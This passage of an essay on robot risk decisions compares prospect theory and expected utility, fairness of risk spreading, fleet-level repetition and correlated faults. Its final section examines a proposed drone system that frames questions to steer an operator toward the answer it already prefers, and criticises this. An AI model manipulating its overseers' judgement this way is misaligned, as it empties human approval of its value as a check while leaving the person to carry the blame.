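This argument doesn't apply in the hallway, where the user saves time but a pedestrian may get hurt, because the user can't consent to that risk on the pedestrian's behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that systems that copy reckless users may endanger other people, and that it may be unclear who is accountable for the harm.

The robot can follow the user when she is more cautious than an expected-reward maximizer, and correct her when she is less cautious, if her caution takes up only her own time, as in the hallway. This rule fails when caution also endangers someone, as in Thoma's example of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003, but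 Thoma thinks many people would reasonably stay in the lane to rule out killing two.

Whether CPT predicts that preference depends on the weighting function. With the standard parameters it favours changing lanes, but with Prelec's weighting function, a parameter of 0.65 and the same value function, it favours staying. A robot that used CPT to follow people's preferences here would therefore put different people at risk depending on which formula the engineer chose.

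Expected utility also has a limitation, because it doesn't account for how fairly risk is shared. Suppose the robot must harm one of two people, and both harms are equally bad. Tossing a fair coin and always picking the same person have the same expected utility, but the coin seems fairer. A similar problem arises with delivery robots if the quickest route always passes the same ward or block of flats. Maximising expected reward puts the whole risk on the people there, and correcting the user's probability weights doesn't change that.

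### The same choice a thousand times

Thoma argues that the reasonable attitude to risk differs between a person deciding about one trip and a manufacturer whose setting may apply to thousands. If the rescue centre makes its choice 100 times, the cautious policy saves 100 people and the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. If cars face the lane choice 100,000 times, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200. Thoma concludes that, from the designer's position, the machines should be risk-neutral in each choice, although an individual facing one choice may reasonably be cautious.

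Over 1,000 trips, the hallway earns about 7,800 points and the long way earns 5,000. The hallway does worse only if there are at least 46 collisions, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. A user's dislike of uncertainty therefore gives a fleet operator almost no reason to avoid the hallway. But about 20 people will almost certainly be hit, so the choice depends on whether −100 is the right value for a collision. If a collision is worse than −240, the long way is better.

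The number of repetitions needed depends on how close the options are. With a 34% chance of saving three people, the risky policy still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100 people over 100 rescues. The centre would need about 27,000 rescues before it was 99% sure to do better by gambling.

The argument also assumes that the trips are independent, as Thoma says. Robots that run the same software tend to share faults. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the collision risk is 1% but thinks there's a 10% chance that a fault with glass doors makes it 11%. Her average estimate is still 2%, so the hallway's expected reward is still 7.8. But if the fault exists, the fleet averages −2.1 a trip, however many trips it makes. The operator is therefore gambling on the fleet as a whole, and a cautious operator could reasonably start with a few robots and count the collisions.

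Thoma's two positions also raise a problem about blame. If the manufacturer chooses the hallway because it does better over thousands of trips, it seems unfair to hold the owner of one robot responsible for a decision she didn't control and might not have made for a single trip.

### Choosing the words that get a yes

An engineer who knows how wording affects people could also leave the robot's objective alone and use wording to change people's answers. De Souza and colleagues intend their model for this purpose. If the mission guidelines call for a yes, the system would tell the drone operator how likely a first-aid kit is to be useful; if they call for a no, it would say how likely the kit is to be wasted. They plan to test this next in a working system.

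There is a case for choosing the wording this way. Any wording influences the answer, whether or not the designer means it to, and both statements are true. The operator has ten seconds, perhaps under stress, and the guidelines may reflect careful thought by people who had more time. If the operator agreed to those guidelines beforehand, the wording could help her keep to them.

But people have the system consult a human because they want a judgement the software can't make. If the software words the question to get the answer it already rates highest, her approval stops being a check on it, though she may still take the blame for the result. The guidelines could be wrong for the situation, and her judgement matters most when they are. Any model trained on her later answers will also partly learn the effect of the system's wording.

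The published curves also suggest that the method could backfire. In the earthquake task, when a kit has a 60% chance of being useful, people say yes about 98% of the time with the positive wording and about 88% with the negative wording. At a 20% chance, the order reverses, and they say yes about 7% of the time with the positive wording and about 17% with the negative. A system that chose the negative wording to discourage a bad use of a kit would have made a yes more likely. The estimates are imprecise, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Some participants said that at first they hadn't noticed there were two kinds of sentence and had looked only at the number. Someone who read "80% chance that the kit will be wasted" that way would see 80% and say yes.

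If so, part of what looks like a framing effect is misreading, and a system that exploits it relies on operators not understanding the question. Showing both figures every time, in the same order, would remove much of that confusion. If the guidelines recommend an answer, the screen can display it as a recommendation, and the operator can then disagree.
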